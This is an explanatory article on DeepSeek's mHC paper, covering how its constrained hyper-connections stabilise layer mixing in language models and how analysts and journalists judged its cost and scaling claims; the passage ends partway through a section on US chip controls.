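# How industry analysts and the media received DeepSeek's mHC paper

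## What the mHC paper proposed and measured

Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections (mHC) is a method for connecting the layers of a large language model. Researchers at DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, China, described it in a paper posted online on 31 December 2025. The paper listed 19 authors, the last of whom was DeepSeek's founder and chief executive, Liang Wenfeng. News stories such as The Star's *DeepSeek stays mum on next AI model release* (2026) soon mentioned him. Coverage began on 1 January with articles such as SiliconANGLE's *DeepSeek develops mHC AI architecture to boost model performance* (2026). Over the following weeks, analysts and journalists interpreted the paper as a way to make training cheaper, an opportunity for smaller companies, a Chinese response to US chip controls and a preview of DeepSeek's next model. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML),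 one of the field's main conferences, later listed *mHC* among its 2026 posters, and DeepSeek used the method in its V4 models, according to its technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

The wiring of neural networks normally interests only specialists, but DeepSeek's mHC paper got a wider audience because of the company's release of R1 eleven months earlier, in January 2025. R1 is a model with open weights for reasoning tasks such as mathematics and coding. It matched or beat OpenAI's o1 on several benchmarks, and DeepSeek's free app overtook ChatGPT in downloads on Apple's App Store, as McKenna (2025), in *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap*, reported. On 27 January shares in Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, fell 17%. The company lost close to $600 billion in value, the largest one-day loss in US history according to NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap*.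 Investors were reacting partly to DeepSeek's statement that it had built a model in two months for under $6 million. That sum covered R1's base model; Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* later put the extra cost of R1 at $294,000.

### Pretraining and the residual connection

A language model learns most of what it knows in pretraining. Engineers split a very large body of text into small pieces, called tokens, and run them through the model, which assigns a probability at each point to every token that might come next. The training loss measures how far off these predictions are. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over the text. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69, and a better model would have a lower loss. The training software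 then calculates how each parameter contributed to the loss and adjusts that parameter slightly. The gradient, the signal that carries this correction, passes from the last layer back to the first.

A typical model has dozens of layers, each with an attention sublayer, which moves information between tokens, and a second sublayer, which processes each token separately. In a Mixture-of-Experts (MoE) model, the second sublayer contains many small networks, and only a few of them run for any given token. Early researchers found that very deep stacks of layers trained badly, often worse than shallower ones. Kaiming He and three colleagues offered a fix in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015). In their design, a layer that performs the calculation F on an input x outputs x + F(x) instead of F(x).

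That small addition is the residual connection. Over a whole stack it gives

final output = original input + F₁ + F₂ + F₃ + … 

where each F is what one layer contributed. The original input arrives at the top with a coefficient of exactly 1, whatever the layers in between have done to it, and the gradient has an equally clear path on the way down. The running total that passes from layer to layer is the residual stream. The shortcut adds no parameters and almost no computation, which helps to explain why nearly every large model still has it.

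It matters that the coefficient is exactly 1. In *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* (2016), He's group considered what would happen if each layer multiplied the shortcut by a different number. These factors multiply along the stack, so the signal grows exponentially if they all exceed 1 and fades if they are all below 1. With a factor of 0.9, less than 0.2% of the original signal remains after 60 layers. Nearly ten years later, the DeepSeek researchers made essentially the same argument against a newer design.

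### Hyper-Connections and how they fail

That design came from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. In *Hyper-Connections*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024) objected that the ordinary residual connection fixes in advance how strongly a layer's input and output combine. They argued that in the most common arrangement, neighbouring deep layers have such similar features that each additional layer contributes less. They wanted the network to learn the connection strengths instead.

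Hyper-Connections (HC) begin by copying the input into several parallel residual streams, usually four. Around each sublayer sit three sets of learned weights. The pre mapping blends the four streams into a single vector of normal width, which the sublayer then processes. The post mapping decides how much of the sublayer's output goes back into each stream. Meanwhile the residual mapping, a four-by-four table of numbers, mixes the streams with one another as they bypass the sublayer. With P for the pre mapping, W for the post mapping and R for the residual mapping, the update is

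new x = R·x + W·F(P·x)

where x now stands for all four streams together. An ordinary residual connection is the special case with one stream and every weight set to 1.

The sublayers, which do most of the model's computation, stay as wide as before, so HC adds very little arithmetic. In ByteDance's 7B model, it raised the computation per token from 13.36 to 13.38 billion operations. An MoE model with 7B parameters, of which 1.3B were active for each token, converged 1.8 times faster with HC than without. After 500 billion tokens, it scored 6 points higher on ARC-Challenge, a test of school science questions. HC needed several streams to improve results. With a single stream it did slightly worse than the ordinary connection, and eight streams were little better than four.

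Zhu and colleagues also reported that HC made training smoother. They saw frequent loss spikes when training their ordinary 7B model and none in their HC runs. But when the DeepSeek researchers trained a 27B model with HC, both its loss and its gradients became unstable, and they traced the instability to the residual mapping.

HC does not constrain what the numbers in R add up to. One table that slightly enlarges the signal does no harm, but the streams pass through a table at every sublayer, and the effects multiply. DeepSeek's 27B model has 60 sublayers across 30 layers. The researchers multiplied the tables together and computed the product's gain, the largest factor by which it could magnify a signal going up the stack or a gradient coming down. The gain peaked at nearly 3,000.

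Small errors in the tables are enough to produce the observed peak. A gain of about 1.143 at each of 60 sublayers compounds to roughly 3,000. The true gain varies from one sublayer to the next, but this constant rate shows why a design can look fine one layer at a time and still be unstable as a whole. A gradient several thousand times too large pushes the parameters far past where they should go.

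DeepSeek attributes the contrast with ByteDance's smooth curves to scale, and there is some outside support for this. In *mHC-lite*, Yang and Gao (2026) trained small language models in three sizes on two public collections of text. HC clearly beat the ordinary residual connection at the two smaller sizes. At the largest it did marginally worse, with a loss of 3.248 against 3.242 on held-out text from one collection and 3.244 against 3.240 on the other. But ByteDance's 7B models were larger still and kept their advantage, so parameter count can't be the full explanation. Differences in data, training settings and architecture probably matter too.

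### The constraint

DeepSeek's remedy keeps the four streams and the three mappings but requires the residual mapping to be a doubly stochastic matrix, meaning that no entry is negative and every row and column sums to 1.

For example, if two streams carry the values 10 and 2, and the table has the rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), the first stream becomes 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2 and the second becomes 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. Some of the signal has moved between the streams, but the total is still 12. A second pass through the same table gives 8.56 and 3.44, which also total 12. If each 0.9 were 1.04 instead, each row would sum to 1.14, and the total would be 13.68 after one pass and about 31,000 after 60.

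Because each row sums to 1 and has no negative entries, each new stream is a weighted average of the old ones and can't exceed the largest of them. Because each column sums to 1, each old stream is shared out completely, and the total across streams stays the same. Both properties hold over many layers, since an average of averages is still an average, and a total that stays the same at every step is the same after 60 steps. In mathematical terms, the product of two doubly stochastic matrices is also doubly stochastic, so a stack of any depth has a gain of 1. With only one stream, the table shrinks to the single number 1, and mHC turns back into x + F(x). The "manifold" in the method's name is the set of all such tables.

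The guarantee covers only the mixing, so the streams can still grow as sublayers add their outputs to them, as in any residual network. Repeated averaging alone would also move both streams in the example towards 6, until they carried the same information. The DeepSeek researchers consider this blending a useful way to fuse features across streams. The streams can also stay different, because the sublayers keep adding different amounts to each one and the model can learn tables that hardly mix them.

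The model must still produce a table that meets the conditions for every token at every sublayer. It first normalises the contents of the four streams and calculates 24 numbers from them: four for the pre mapping, four for the post mapping and 16 for the residual mapping. A squashing function keeps the pre weights between 0 and 1 and the post weights between 0 and 2, so that positive and negative contributions can't cancel each other out. The 16 numbers for the residual mapping can initially have any size or sign, so the model takes the exponential of each one to make it positive.

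DeepSeek then applies the Sinkhorn-Knopp algorithm, a procedure from the 1960s. It divides every number by the sum of its column, then divides every number by the sum of its row, and repeats. Dividing by the row sums moves the column sums slightly away from 1, but by less each time. For a table with the rows (4, 1) and (2, 3), the columns sum to 1.035 and 0.965 after one round, and to 1.006 and 0.994 after two. DeepSeek runs 20 rounds.

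Twenty rounds give only an approximation. Each round ends by normalizing the rows, so the remaining error is in the columns, whose sums determine the gradient gain in the backward pass. In DeepSeek's 27B model, this gain therefore deviated slightly from 1 at single sublayers and reached a maximum of about 1.6 across the whole stack. That maximum is above the theoretical value of 1 but far below 3,000.

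Yang and Gao think the approximation is more worrying. Sinkhorn-Knopp converges slowly when the entries of a table differ enormously in size, and exponentials can easily produce such tables. In their own mHC models, about 28% of the input tables had a largest entry at least ten trillion times the smallest. After 20 rounds, a column in a single table could still be off by as much as 100%, and the error across a 24-layer network reached 220%. Their alternative uses the fact that any doubly stochastic table is a weighted average of reshufflings. The two-stream table above, for instance, is 90% "leave the streams alone" and 10% "swap them". Four streams have only 24 possible reshufflings, so a model can learn the 24 weights directly and get an exact table without any rounds. Even an error of 220% means a gain of about 3, so the criticism does limited damage to DeepSeek's main result. But it does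 mean that showing mHC is stable in practice takes measurements as well as the theorem.

### The experiments

The DeepSeek researchers pretrained MoE models with about 3B, 9B and 27B parameters, modelled on the company's earlier DeepSeek-V3. The 27B model, which supplied the main results, uses 4.1B parameters per token and was trained on 262 billion tokens. They built three versions of it: a baseline with ordinary residual connections, one with HC and one with mHC. The HC and mHC versions had four streams each. The researchers also trained a separate 3B model on about a trillion tokens to test whether the benefit would last through a long run.

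The 27B model with mHC finished training with a loss 0.021 lower than the baseline's. Because the loss is logarithmic, this means the model gave the correct next token a probability about 2% higher on average. The difference is easier to see in the benchmark scores, where higher is better.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Baseline | HC | mHC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | Hard reasoning tasks | 43.8 | 48.9 | 51.0 |
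| DROP | Reading with counting and arithmetic | 47.0 | 51.6 | 53.9 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics word problems | 46.7 | 53.2 | 53.8 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing a sensible continuation | 73.7 | 74.3 | 74.7 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 22.0 | 26.4 | 26.0 |
| MMLU | Knowledge across many subjects | 59.0 | 63.0 | 63.4 |
| PIQA | Everyday physical reasoning | 78.5 | 79.9 | 80.5 |
| TriviaQA | Factual questions | 54.3 | 56.3 | 57.6 |

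The mHC model beat the baseline on all eight tests, by 4.5 points on average. HC, despite its instability, beat the baseline by 3.6 points on average, so roughly four fifths of the gain in scores comes from ByteDance's idea of using several streams, and the rest comes from DeepSeek's constraint. The constraint mainly makes training more reliable, which matters more as runs get longer and more expensive.

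mHC's margins over HC are small. HC scored slightly higher on MATH, so SiliconANGLE slightly overstated the results when it reported that the mHC models did better on all eight benchmarks. The researchers published one score for each model and test and did not indicate how much a second run might differ. Benchmark scores can be noisy in pretraining. Zhu and colleagues left some tests out of their own analysis because the results swung by more than 20% between neighbouring checkpoints. Gaps of 0.4 points between HC and mHC could easily be due to chance, but mHC's gains of around 7 points over the baseline on BBH, DROP and GSM8K are much harder to explain by chance.

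The advantage over the baseline also held up in larger models, shrinking only slightly between 3B and 27B, although three model sizes are limited evidence of a trend. The researchers added that larger in-house training runs supported the result, but gave no figures for them. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka pointed out in *Recent Developments in LLM Architectures* that the published tests went no further than an experimental 27B model.

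Yang and Gao also found an improvement when they trained small models. In all six of their comparisons, mHC reached a lower loss on held-out text than the ordinary residual connection, by between 0.036 and 0.093. On both collections of text, the margin was smallest for the largest model. Yang and Gao are outside DeepSeek and were looking for faults in the method, so their results are fairly good evidence that the improvement is real at small scale.

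Training with four streams took 6.7% longer than training the baseline, a figure that SiliconANGLE misprinted as 6.27%. The increase would have been larger without careful engineering, largely because a wider residual stream means more data to move through memory. DeepSeek's engineers merged many small operations into a few custom kernels, discarded intermediate results and recalculated them later, and rearranged the traffic between chips to overlap with computation. Raschka notes that the 6.7% applies to DeepSeek's own training setup. Training could well slow down more for a team without those kernels.

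The baseline in all of these comparisons is an ordinary residual model trained on the same number of tokens. A run that would have taken 100 days takes nearly 107 with mHC and yields a better model. The DeepSeek researchers did not report a cheaper training run or calculate how much longer the baseline would have had to train to match the mHC model's quality.

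## Techzine's comparison with highways

Two explanations of mHC from January 2026 used roads as a comparison. One was *DeepSeek breakthrough gives LLMs the highways it has long needed*, a short article on Techzine, a European technology news site. Its "playful analogy" was that mHC "builds highways within AI models where previously only backroads existed".

Techzine noted that language models improve with size but can't grow forever, so researchers need ways to get more out of smaller ones. MoE is one way, but Techzine considered mHC more fundamental because it changes how information travels through the model. The ordinary residual connection is safe but is only a simple one-to-one conduit. HC offered richer routes in September 2024, but a model with too many of them lost stability and stopped learning. mHC made the idea workable by giving those routes a mathematical structure.

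As a short history this is sound, but the roads are a less reliable guide to how the method works.

### Highways before mHC

The back roads in Techzine's picture must be ordinary residual connections, since those are what mHC replaces. But a residual connection already works like a highway, carrying the signal from the bottom of the stack to the top without a stop. More than ten years before Techzine's comparison, Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber (2015), in *Highway Networks*, described paths that carry information across many layers without weakening it, and called them "information highways". The paper appeared in May 2015, some months before Kaiming He's group published the residual connection.

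A highway layer computes

output = T × H(x) + (1 − T) × x

where H is the layer's own calculation and T is a gate, which the layer learns to set between 0 and 1 depending on the input. When T is near 0, the input passes through almost untouched. When T is near 1, the layer's result replaces it. Srivastava and colleagues trained highway networks and plain networks of 10, 20, 50 and 100 layers to recognise handwritten digits, with roughly equal numbers of parameters. The plain networks got much worse as they got deeper, while the highway networks trained well at every depth. A residual connection has no gate. Both coefficients stay at 1, so the through road is always open.

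Language models therefore had highways long before mHC. ByteDance's HC widened them but also put them at risk, because once the streams pass through unconstrained mixing tables, the original input no longer reaches the top with a coefficient of 1. DeepSeek made the wider highways safe to use with *mHC*, which its researchers describe as a way to restore that property.

### Lanes, rules and collisions

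The cryptocurrency exchange MEXC reposted an article from the news site Cryptopolitan, *DeepSeek’s mHC debut meets skepticism ahead of peer validation*, that attributes the other road comparison to Song Linqi, an associate professor of computer science at City University of Hong Kong. Song compared the residual network to a one-lane expressway and HC to one with several lanes, and warned that many lanes without proper rules could lead to more collisions.

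The lanes correspond to the four streams, each as wide as the original road. In DeepSeek's V4-Pro, according to Raschka, each stream holds 7,168 numbers per token, for a total of 28,672. The rules correspond to the doubly stochastic constraint, which lets traffic change lanes without any appearing or disappearing. The sublayers are like service stations that have stayed the same size while the road has grown. Some traffic from all four lanes merges into one lane to enter a station and spreads out again when it leaves.

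"Collision" is a weaker match. Cars that collide stop, whereas traffic in DeepSeek's HC model grew out of control, as if about 114 cars left each junction for every 100 that entered. The growth also took time to cause trouble. ByteDance's design starts training with mixing tables that keep every stream in its own lane, which means a gain of exactly 1, but the tables change as the model learns. In DeepSeek's run, the loss jumped at around step 12,000 (a step is one round of adjustments to the parameters). The closest thing to a collision in HC is a positive and a negative contribution cancelling out. mHC also prevents this, but the DeepSeek researchers gave no measurement of how much damage it had been doing.

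Techzine blamed the instability on having too many hyper-connections. If that means too many streams, ByteDance's own experiments contradict it. Zhu and colleagues trained versions of a 1B model on 500 billion tokens with different numbers of streams:

| Version | Loss on held-out text | Average benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary residual connection | 2.811 | 62.5% |
| HC, 1 stream | 2.819 | 62.3% |
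| HC, 2 streams | 2.802 | 63.0% |
| HC, 4 streams | 2.781 | 63.8% |
| HC, 8 streams | 2.778 | 62.8% |

Lanes five to eight weren't worth adding, but they did no visible harm to stability, as the eight-stream run had no loss spikes. DeepSeek's unstable HC model and its stable mHC model both had four streams, so the number of lanes can't explain the difference in stability.

Techzine's explanation works better if "too many" refers to depth, because every sublayer has its own mixing table and each table multiplies the effect of the ones before. Even so, the HC model kept learning. It finished training and beat the baseline on all eight of DeepSeek's benchmarks.

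Song's analogy is the better of the two. It starts with an expressway, compares HC to extra lanes, and attributes the danger to missing rules, which matches DeepSeek's measurements.

### Bigger models and intelligent roads

Techzine also wrote that, until now, the only way to make a model smarter had been to make it bigger. Taken literally, this is wrong, because a model of fixed size also improves with more or better training. DeepSeek made its own R1 by training an existing base model further, without enlarging it. In 2024, HC improved models while barely changing their size, and in 2015, highway networks outperformed plain ones with the same number of parameters.

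A narrower version of the claim is true, though. HC and mHC widen the residual stream with very little extra arithmetic because they don't also widen the vectors that the sublayers process. In an ordinary model, the stream and those vectors have the same width, so engineers can't widen one without the other. Most of the arithmetic consists of multiplying by tables that grow in both directions as the width increases, so a stream four times as wide would need about sixteen times as much arithmetic.

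The DeepSeek researchers present stream width as another dimension for scaling, alongside compute and the amount of training data. In their view, mHC is a way to make a model bigger by widening its stream, which used to require too many resources.

This also undermines Techzine's most quotable line, "instead of building more roads, it makes the roads themselves intelligent". mHC does add roads, since it has four full-width streams where an ordinary model has one, and the extra streams increase memory traffic. For each number in a stream's width, an ordinary residual connection reads two numbers from memory and writes one at every sublayer. HC with four streams reads about 21 and writes about 13, more than eleven times as much in total.

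DeepSeek's custom kernels reduced this memory traffic considerably. In the operation that mixes the streams and adds the sublayer's output, they cut the reads from 13 to 5 and the writes from 12 to 4. The wider road did cause congestion in the chips' memory, and much of the engineering went into reducing it. Techzine leaves this out when it describes richer traffic "without causing congestion". The remaining delay is part of the 6.7% increase in training time.

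The word "intelligent" is easier to defend, because the model calculates its mixing weights separately for every token, so the route depends on the token. Extra lanes help even without this. ByteDance also tested HC with learned weights that are the same for every token, and with four streams the loss was 2.791, still better than the ordinary model's 2.811. The extra lanes do need learned weights of some kind. If four streams start as copies, never mix, and all feed into and receive from the sublayers equally, they remain copies, and the model behaves like an ordinary one. ByteDance's results show that learned weights on a single stream don't help either. The improvement needs both, so "as well as building more roads" would have been accurate.

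The intelligence also came from ByteDance. DeepSeek's contribution was to restrict what the model could learn to do with it.

ByteDance has tried something closer to what Techzine described. *Frac-Connections* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the hidden state, the vector that passes between layers, into several parts instead of copying it. This is like repainting a road with more, narrower lanes. The method uses less memory than HC and keeps only some of its benefits, but it clearly outperformed ordinary residual connections in experiments that went up to a 7B MoE model and 3 trillion tokens.

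In *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026), researchers at Huawei examined how DeepSeek's V4-Flash uses its four streams, the lanes in the highway comparison. They found that a typical sublayer effectively used about two of them. The dominant stream changed from layer to layer, and the streams carried distinct information, so the model wasn't simply ignoring two of the four. The streams mixed mainly in the early layers, and from layer 22 to layer 42 each one mostly continued on its own. When the researchers removed the weakest path for reading or writing, the average score on six tasks fell by at most 0.38 percentage points, according to a Chinese news report, 新浪科技's *DeepSeek mHC多流残差坍塌失效了？* (2026).

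This is a little surprising, because DeepSeek's early tests pointed to lane-changing as the main source of HC's gains. The learned residual mapping alone lowered the loss by 0.022, and adding the learned pre and post mappings lowered it by only another 0.005. The constraint may account for some of the difference. An unconstrained table can make identical streams diverge by enlarging one and shrinking another. A doubly stochastic table can only average them, and the average of four identical streams is the same stream. In mHC, identical streams can therefore diverge only through what the sublayers write to them, which makes the entrances and exits more important than the lane changes.

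### What Techzine expected to happen

Techzine's firmest forecast was that mHC would "undoubtedly" lead to effective smaller models. There is some reason to expect this, since a method that improves a model without enlarging it should let a smaller model match a slightly larger one, and Yang and Gao found gains in small models. But "undoubtedly" was a strong word to use within weeks of the paper's release.

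The next forecast, that MoE and mHC together might put high-quality models on local devices or modest hardware, is harder to support. MoE reduces the computation for each token, but the device still has to store the whole model. DeepSeek's 27B model uses only 4.1B parameters for each token, yet all 27B take up about 54 gigabytes at the common precision of two bytes each. mHC doesn't reduce that size. It could help indirectly if it improved a phone-sized model enough to match a much bigger one, but DeepSeek only compared mHC with baselines of the same size.

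MEXC reported a different doubt from Guo Song, a professor at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, who thought the infrastructure behind mHC might be too advanced for companies to use on mobile hardware. The streams are unlikely to be the problem, since the four in V4-Flash total only 16,384 numbers per token. The specialised kernels seem a more likely obstacle, because engineers would have to write versions of them for phone chips.

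Techzine also expected renewed market volatility. R1 had made investors question the endless expansion of AI computing clusters, and Techzine thought those doubts might return. But R1 had reached the public as a working product. Edith Lin wrote in the South China Morning Post in January 2025 that DeepSeek's chatbot had been Hong Kong's most downloaded free app for two days in a row. The mHC paper did not offer investors an app or lower training costs, so there was less reason to expect a similar market reaction.

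Techzine suggested that a future DeepSeek-R2 could suddenly take the lead, depending on its scale and on whether other companies had already developed the same ideas in secret. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* shows that DeepSeek later adopted mHC in models named V4, not R2.

Techzine's most useful reservation was that outsiders didn't know exactly how GPT-5, Gemini 3 or Claude 4.5 worked, so OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could have been far ahead of anything in DeepSeek's paper. ByteDance had published HC more than a year earlier, which gave every large lab time to try it, run into the same instability and find its own fix. Techzine also cautioned that the true value of mHC remained to be seen, though it had just declared the smaller models beyond doubt.

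## IBM and other analysts on cheaper pretraining instead of brute force

Techzine focused mostly on how mHC would affect the models, while other commentators were more interested in its effect on cost. IBM's news site, Think, ran an article by Aili McConnon headlined *Did DeepSeek just make training cheap?* Chris Hay, a distinguished engineer at IBM, told Think that training is the expensive part of building a model and that DeepSeek wants to get more from each dollar it spends on pretraining.

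On 9 January 2026 Hay also appeared on IBM's weekly podcast, Mixture of Experts, with Kaoutar El Maghraoui, who works on AI hardware at IBM. The panel spent about 13 minutes on mHC. The episode page, IBM's *CES 2026 AI highlights*, describes mHC as a smarter way to train models, one that "prioritizes efficiency over brute-force scaling".

Hay's argument is about getting more from each dollar rather than spending less, so it is more modest than the headline and easier to defend.

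### More from each dollar

DeepSeek's own figures support Hay's view that pretraining takes most of the money. Training DeepSeek-V3, the model underneath R1, cost about $5.5 million, according to IBM's *DeepSeek's reasoning AI shows power of small models, efficiently trained*. That is nearly 19 times the $294,000 DeepSeek spent turning V3 into R1, so a small improvement in pretraining can be worth more than a large one in a later stage. Hay called the cost and speed of V3's training "really impressive" at the time.

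mHC is an improvement of this kind. If an ordinary pretraining run costs $10 million and the bill rises in line with training time, the same run with mHC costs about $10.67 million and produces a better model.

Reliability also saves money. When the loss jumps partway through a long run, engineers may have to return to a saved copy of the model and repeat days of work, or abandon the run. That risk would make many developers hesitate to use ByteDance's HC in a large run, even though HC accounts for most of the improvement in DeepSeek's benchmark scores. mHC offers that improvement without the same risk.

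Hay's premise that training is the expensive part depends on how much people use the model. A company pays for pretraining once but pays for inference, or running the finished model, every time someone sends a request. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, argues in Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis* that inference will be a bigger market than oil. mHC lowers the cost of inference only if it makes a small model good enough to replace a larger one.

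### The limits of brute force

El Maghraoui also argued on the podcast that improving models by adding data, compute and parameters is becoming less efficient, and that only a few large companies can afford to continue.

The arithmetic of scaling explains why. As developers add compute, a model's loss tends to fall along a power law, so each tenfold increase removes roughly the same fraction of the loss that better training could still remove. Suppose that fraction is a third and that a $1 million run leaves 0.9 of removable loss:

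| Cost of the run | Removable loss left | Improvement on the previous run |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0.90 | – |
| $10 million | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| $100 million | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern is typical. The first improvement costs an extra $9 million. The second is smaller and costs an extra $90 million, so each additional dollar buys only a fifteenth as much improvement. A company with $10 million to spend can't afford the second step.

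A better architecture gives a developer a lower loss at any given training budget. The gain is worth more to companies with larger budgets, because matching it with more compute would cost them more. El Maghraoui's argument is therefore a reason for the richest companies to adopt mHC, as well as for poorer ones to try it.

All of this assumes that the improvement holds at larger scale. If mHC's advantage shrinks as models grow, the method will help least where compute is most expensive. Guo Song, the Hong Kong professor whom MEXC quoted on mobile hardware, warned that it was too early to conclude that mHC would work for frontier models. According to the same article, current models typically have hundreds of billions of parameters, while the largest in DeepSeek's published tests had 27 billion. Guo was more positive about the direction of research, and thought the paper might mark a move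 from small modifications of existing designs towards models built from theory.

Later evidence for El Maghraoui's general point came from Magic, an AI company with far fewer chips than the largest labs. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (September 2026) describes how the company matched the base version of DeepSeek's V4-Pro with about a fiftieth of the compute, for around $0.5 million. Better methods can clearly replace much brute force. But V4-Pro already uses mHC, so Magic's fiftyfold advantage must have come largely from other improvements. mHC contributes to smarter scaling, but its contribution is probably fairly small.

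### Custom chips and IBM's interest

El Maghraoui also said that mHC suits hardware better and would fit custom accelerators (chips designed specifically for AI), such as IBM's.

There is a good technical case for this. Each Sinkhorn-Knopp round on a four-by-four table takes 56 additions and divisions, so twenty rounds at each of 60 sublayers come to about 67,000 operations per token. DeepSeek's 27B model needs roughly 8 billion operations to process a token, so the rounds add less than 0.001%. The work is also predictable. Every token goes through the same number of rounds on a table of the same size, so chip designers can plan for it. The small networks in an MoE model are harder to plan for because which ones run depends on the token.

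mHC suits hardware much better than widening the whole model does, but its memory traffic makes it harder on a chip than an ordinary residual connection. An accelerator with fast memory close to its processors might handle mHC's residual streams well, but somebody would have to write new kernels for it.

Before mHC, El Maghraoui had already drawn attention to DeepSeek's efficient architecture and its joint design of software and hardware, in 2025 comments to McConnon and Nicoud for *DeepSeek goes global, AI goes local*. Patel similarly argues that developers can turn "a 2x here and a 2x there" into a hundredfold gain by optimising the model, the kernels and the chip together. That would take nearly seven doublings, and mHC alone doesn't provide one.

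Patel's main example also shows a difficulty for custom chips, which is that a design closely fitted to one chip may run badly on another. DeepSeek shaped the small networks in its MoE models to fit Nvidia's Hopper chips, and Google's TPUs struggle to run them. Measurements on IBM's accelerators would be needed to show whether mHC runs well on them.

IBM has a commercial interest in this question because it sells both AI hardware and AI models. IBM's *Manus, vibe coding, scaling laws and Perplexity’s AI phone* lists El Maghraoui as a manager at the company's AI Hardware Center. Some of IBM's hardware, such as its Spyre accelerator, is mainly for inference, so a good match between Spyre and mHC would do little to make pretraining cheaper.

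IBM had already been making a version of this argument for a year. Goldman (2025), in *IBM’s CEO touted DeepSeek AI as a validation of his strategy*, described how Arvind Krishna, IBM's chief executive, cited DeepSeek in January 2025 after strong quarterly results and a 12% rise in IBM's shares. A few days later, Krishna published an opinion piece in Fortune under a headline that began "DeepSeek proved us right". Krishna wrote in *IBM CEO* (2025) that many people had assumed a cutting-edge model required more than $1 billion and thousands of the latest chips.

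According to the podcast's page, the opinions are the participants' own and don't necessarily reflect IBM's views. This disclaimer is standard, but there is no sign that Hay or El Maghraoui was repeating company talking points. Their argument about diminishing returns would be just as good from someone with nothing to sell. The hardware claim deserves more caution, because El Maghraoui's example was her employer's own product and neither she nor DeepSeek had published tests of mHC on it.

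### The end of the "muscle head" era

The technology research firm Constellation Research went further than IBM's engineers. In *DeepSeek's paper latest evidence AI muscle head era coming to end* (2026), published on 2 January, it used "muscle head" to describe answering every problem with more chips, data centres, energy and debt. The firm expected "more engineering excellence and less muscle head logic" in 2026, but thought mHC itself was unlikely to get much attention so soon after New Year's Day.

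Constellation treated the paper as one sign among several. Investors were questioning the debts and capital spending of companies such as Oracle and Meta. Communities were starting to resist data centres, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Governor Ron DeSantis, who agree on little, both opposed the building boom. Google and Amazon had their own chips that competed with Nvidia's. Nvidia had licensed technology from Groq, a maker of inference chips, and hired most of its staff. China had good reason to develop architectures that needed less compute.

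These are reasonable grounds for expecting companies to care more about efficiency, but most have little to do with pretraining. Groq's technology makes inference cheaper, and Constellation itself thought inference was becoming "the main event". Local opposition and nervous lenders could limit how much companies build, but neither is evidence of how much compute a good model needs.

The mHC paper is weak evidence for Constellation's conclusion that AI would become far more efficient and that this "potentially means less compute". Constellation quoted DeepSeek's summary, in which the researchers claim "negligible computational overhead", but even negligible overhead adds some compute. The paper is about how to scale up models without making training unstable.

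Even a method that did reduce the compute needed for a given model might not reduce total spending. In early 2025, during the argument over R1, SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates* noted that better algorithms regularly let developers match an older model with less compute. For example, models that run on a laptop can now perform about as well as GPT-3, which once needed a supercomputer to train. But the report also observed that labs respond by spending "more in absolute dollars to get even more intelligence for their buck".

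After matching V4-Pro's base model for about $0.5 million, Magic increased the compute tenfold in 2026 and spent around $4 million on a better model. That was still a small sum for the industry, but it was eight times what Magic had needed to catch up. The largest companies had many reasons to do the same, and their spending kept rising through 2026. Constellation was right that efficiency mattered more, but wrong to expect it to replace brute force, because companies could use both.

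### Wei Sun on a better model for slightly more

Wei Sun, an analyst at the market research firm Counterpoint Research, told Business Insider that mHC was a "striking breakthrough", the most quoted verdict on the method. According to reports of her comments, she expected training to cost slightly more, not less, and performance to improve by much more.

DeepSeek's results support the direction of both claims, but "much more" is harder to judge. The average score across the eight benchmarks rose by about 8%, slightly more than the 6.7% increase in training time. The rise was 16% on BBH and just over 1% on HellaSwag. Percentage increases in test scores and training time aren't really comparable anyway.

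A fairer test of Sun's claim is how much an ordinary model would gain from 6.7% more training. It would probably gain very little, because returns diminish. On the invented curve above, 6.7% more compute removes only about 1% of the removable loss, which would be unlikely to raise a BBH score by seven points. By this standard, Sun's assessment holds up well, at least for models of the size DeepSeek tested.

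Sun was describing a developer who uses the same amount of training data, pays a little more and gets a better model, which is different from making pretraining cheaper. To save money, a developer would have to stop the mHC run as soon as it matched the ordinary model's quality, and early enough to offset the slower training.

Journalists often conflated these claims. In *DeepSeek boasts another AI “breakthrough”*, published in the Canadian business newsletter The Peak, Scollon (2026) first explained that mHC lets developers build better systems "without spending much more money". A few lines later, he suggested that DeepSeek might have found a way to match or exceed the best models "at a much lower cost". The first statement is close to Sun's. Supporting the second would require evidence about what other companies' models cost and how well DeepSeek's next model performed, and the mHC paper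 contains neither.

Others made the stronger claim that mHC lowers costs. An aggregator's summary of ZDNET's *How DeepSeek's new way to train advanced AI models could disrupt everything* presented mHC as a way to scale language models "with much lower computational cost". OODA Loop's *DeepSeek kicks off 2026 with paper signalling push to train bigger models* put "for less" in its headline, but the text made the weaker claim that mHC was part of DeepSeek's effort to make its models more cost-effective. A model can become more cost-effective even if its price rises, as long as its quality improves enough.

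## The paper as an answer to chip limits and a preview of DeepSeek's next model

Some readers were more interested in what the paper revealed about DeepSeek than in mHC's overhead. Bloomberg and the South China Morning Post saw DeepSeek as working around a shortage of advanced chips, while other observers searched the paper for clues to the company's next model.

### Working with fewer chips

The US has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Bloomberg presented mHC as an example of how Chinese companies try to compete with the likes of OpenAI without free access to Nvidia's chips, in an article that The Star ran as *DeepSeek touts new training method as China pushes AI efficiency*. Bloomberg wrote that the restrictions had forced researchers towards "unconventional methods and architectures". The South China Morning Post made a milder connection. It wrote in the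 opening of its first report, which OODA Loop reproduced, that DeepSeek was trying to keep pace with US rivals that had more money and computing power.

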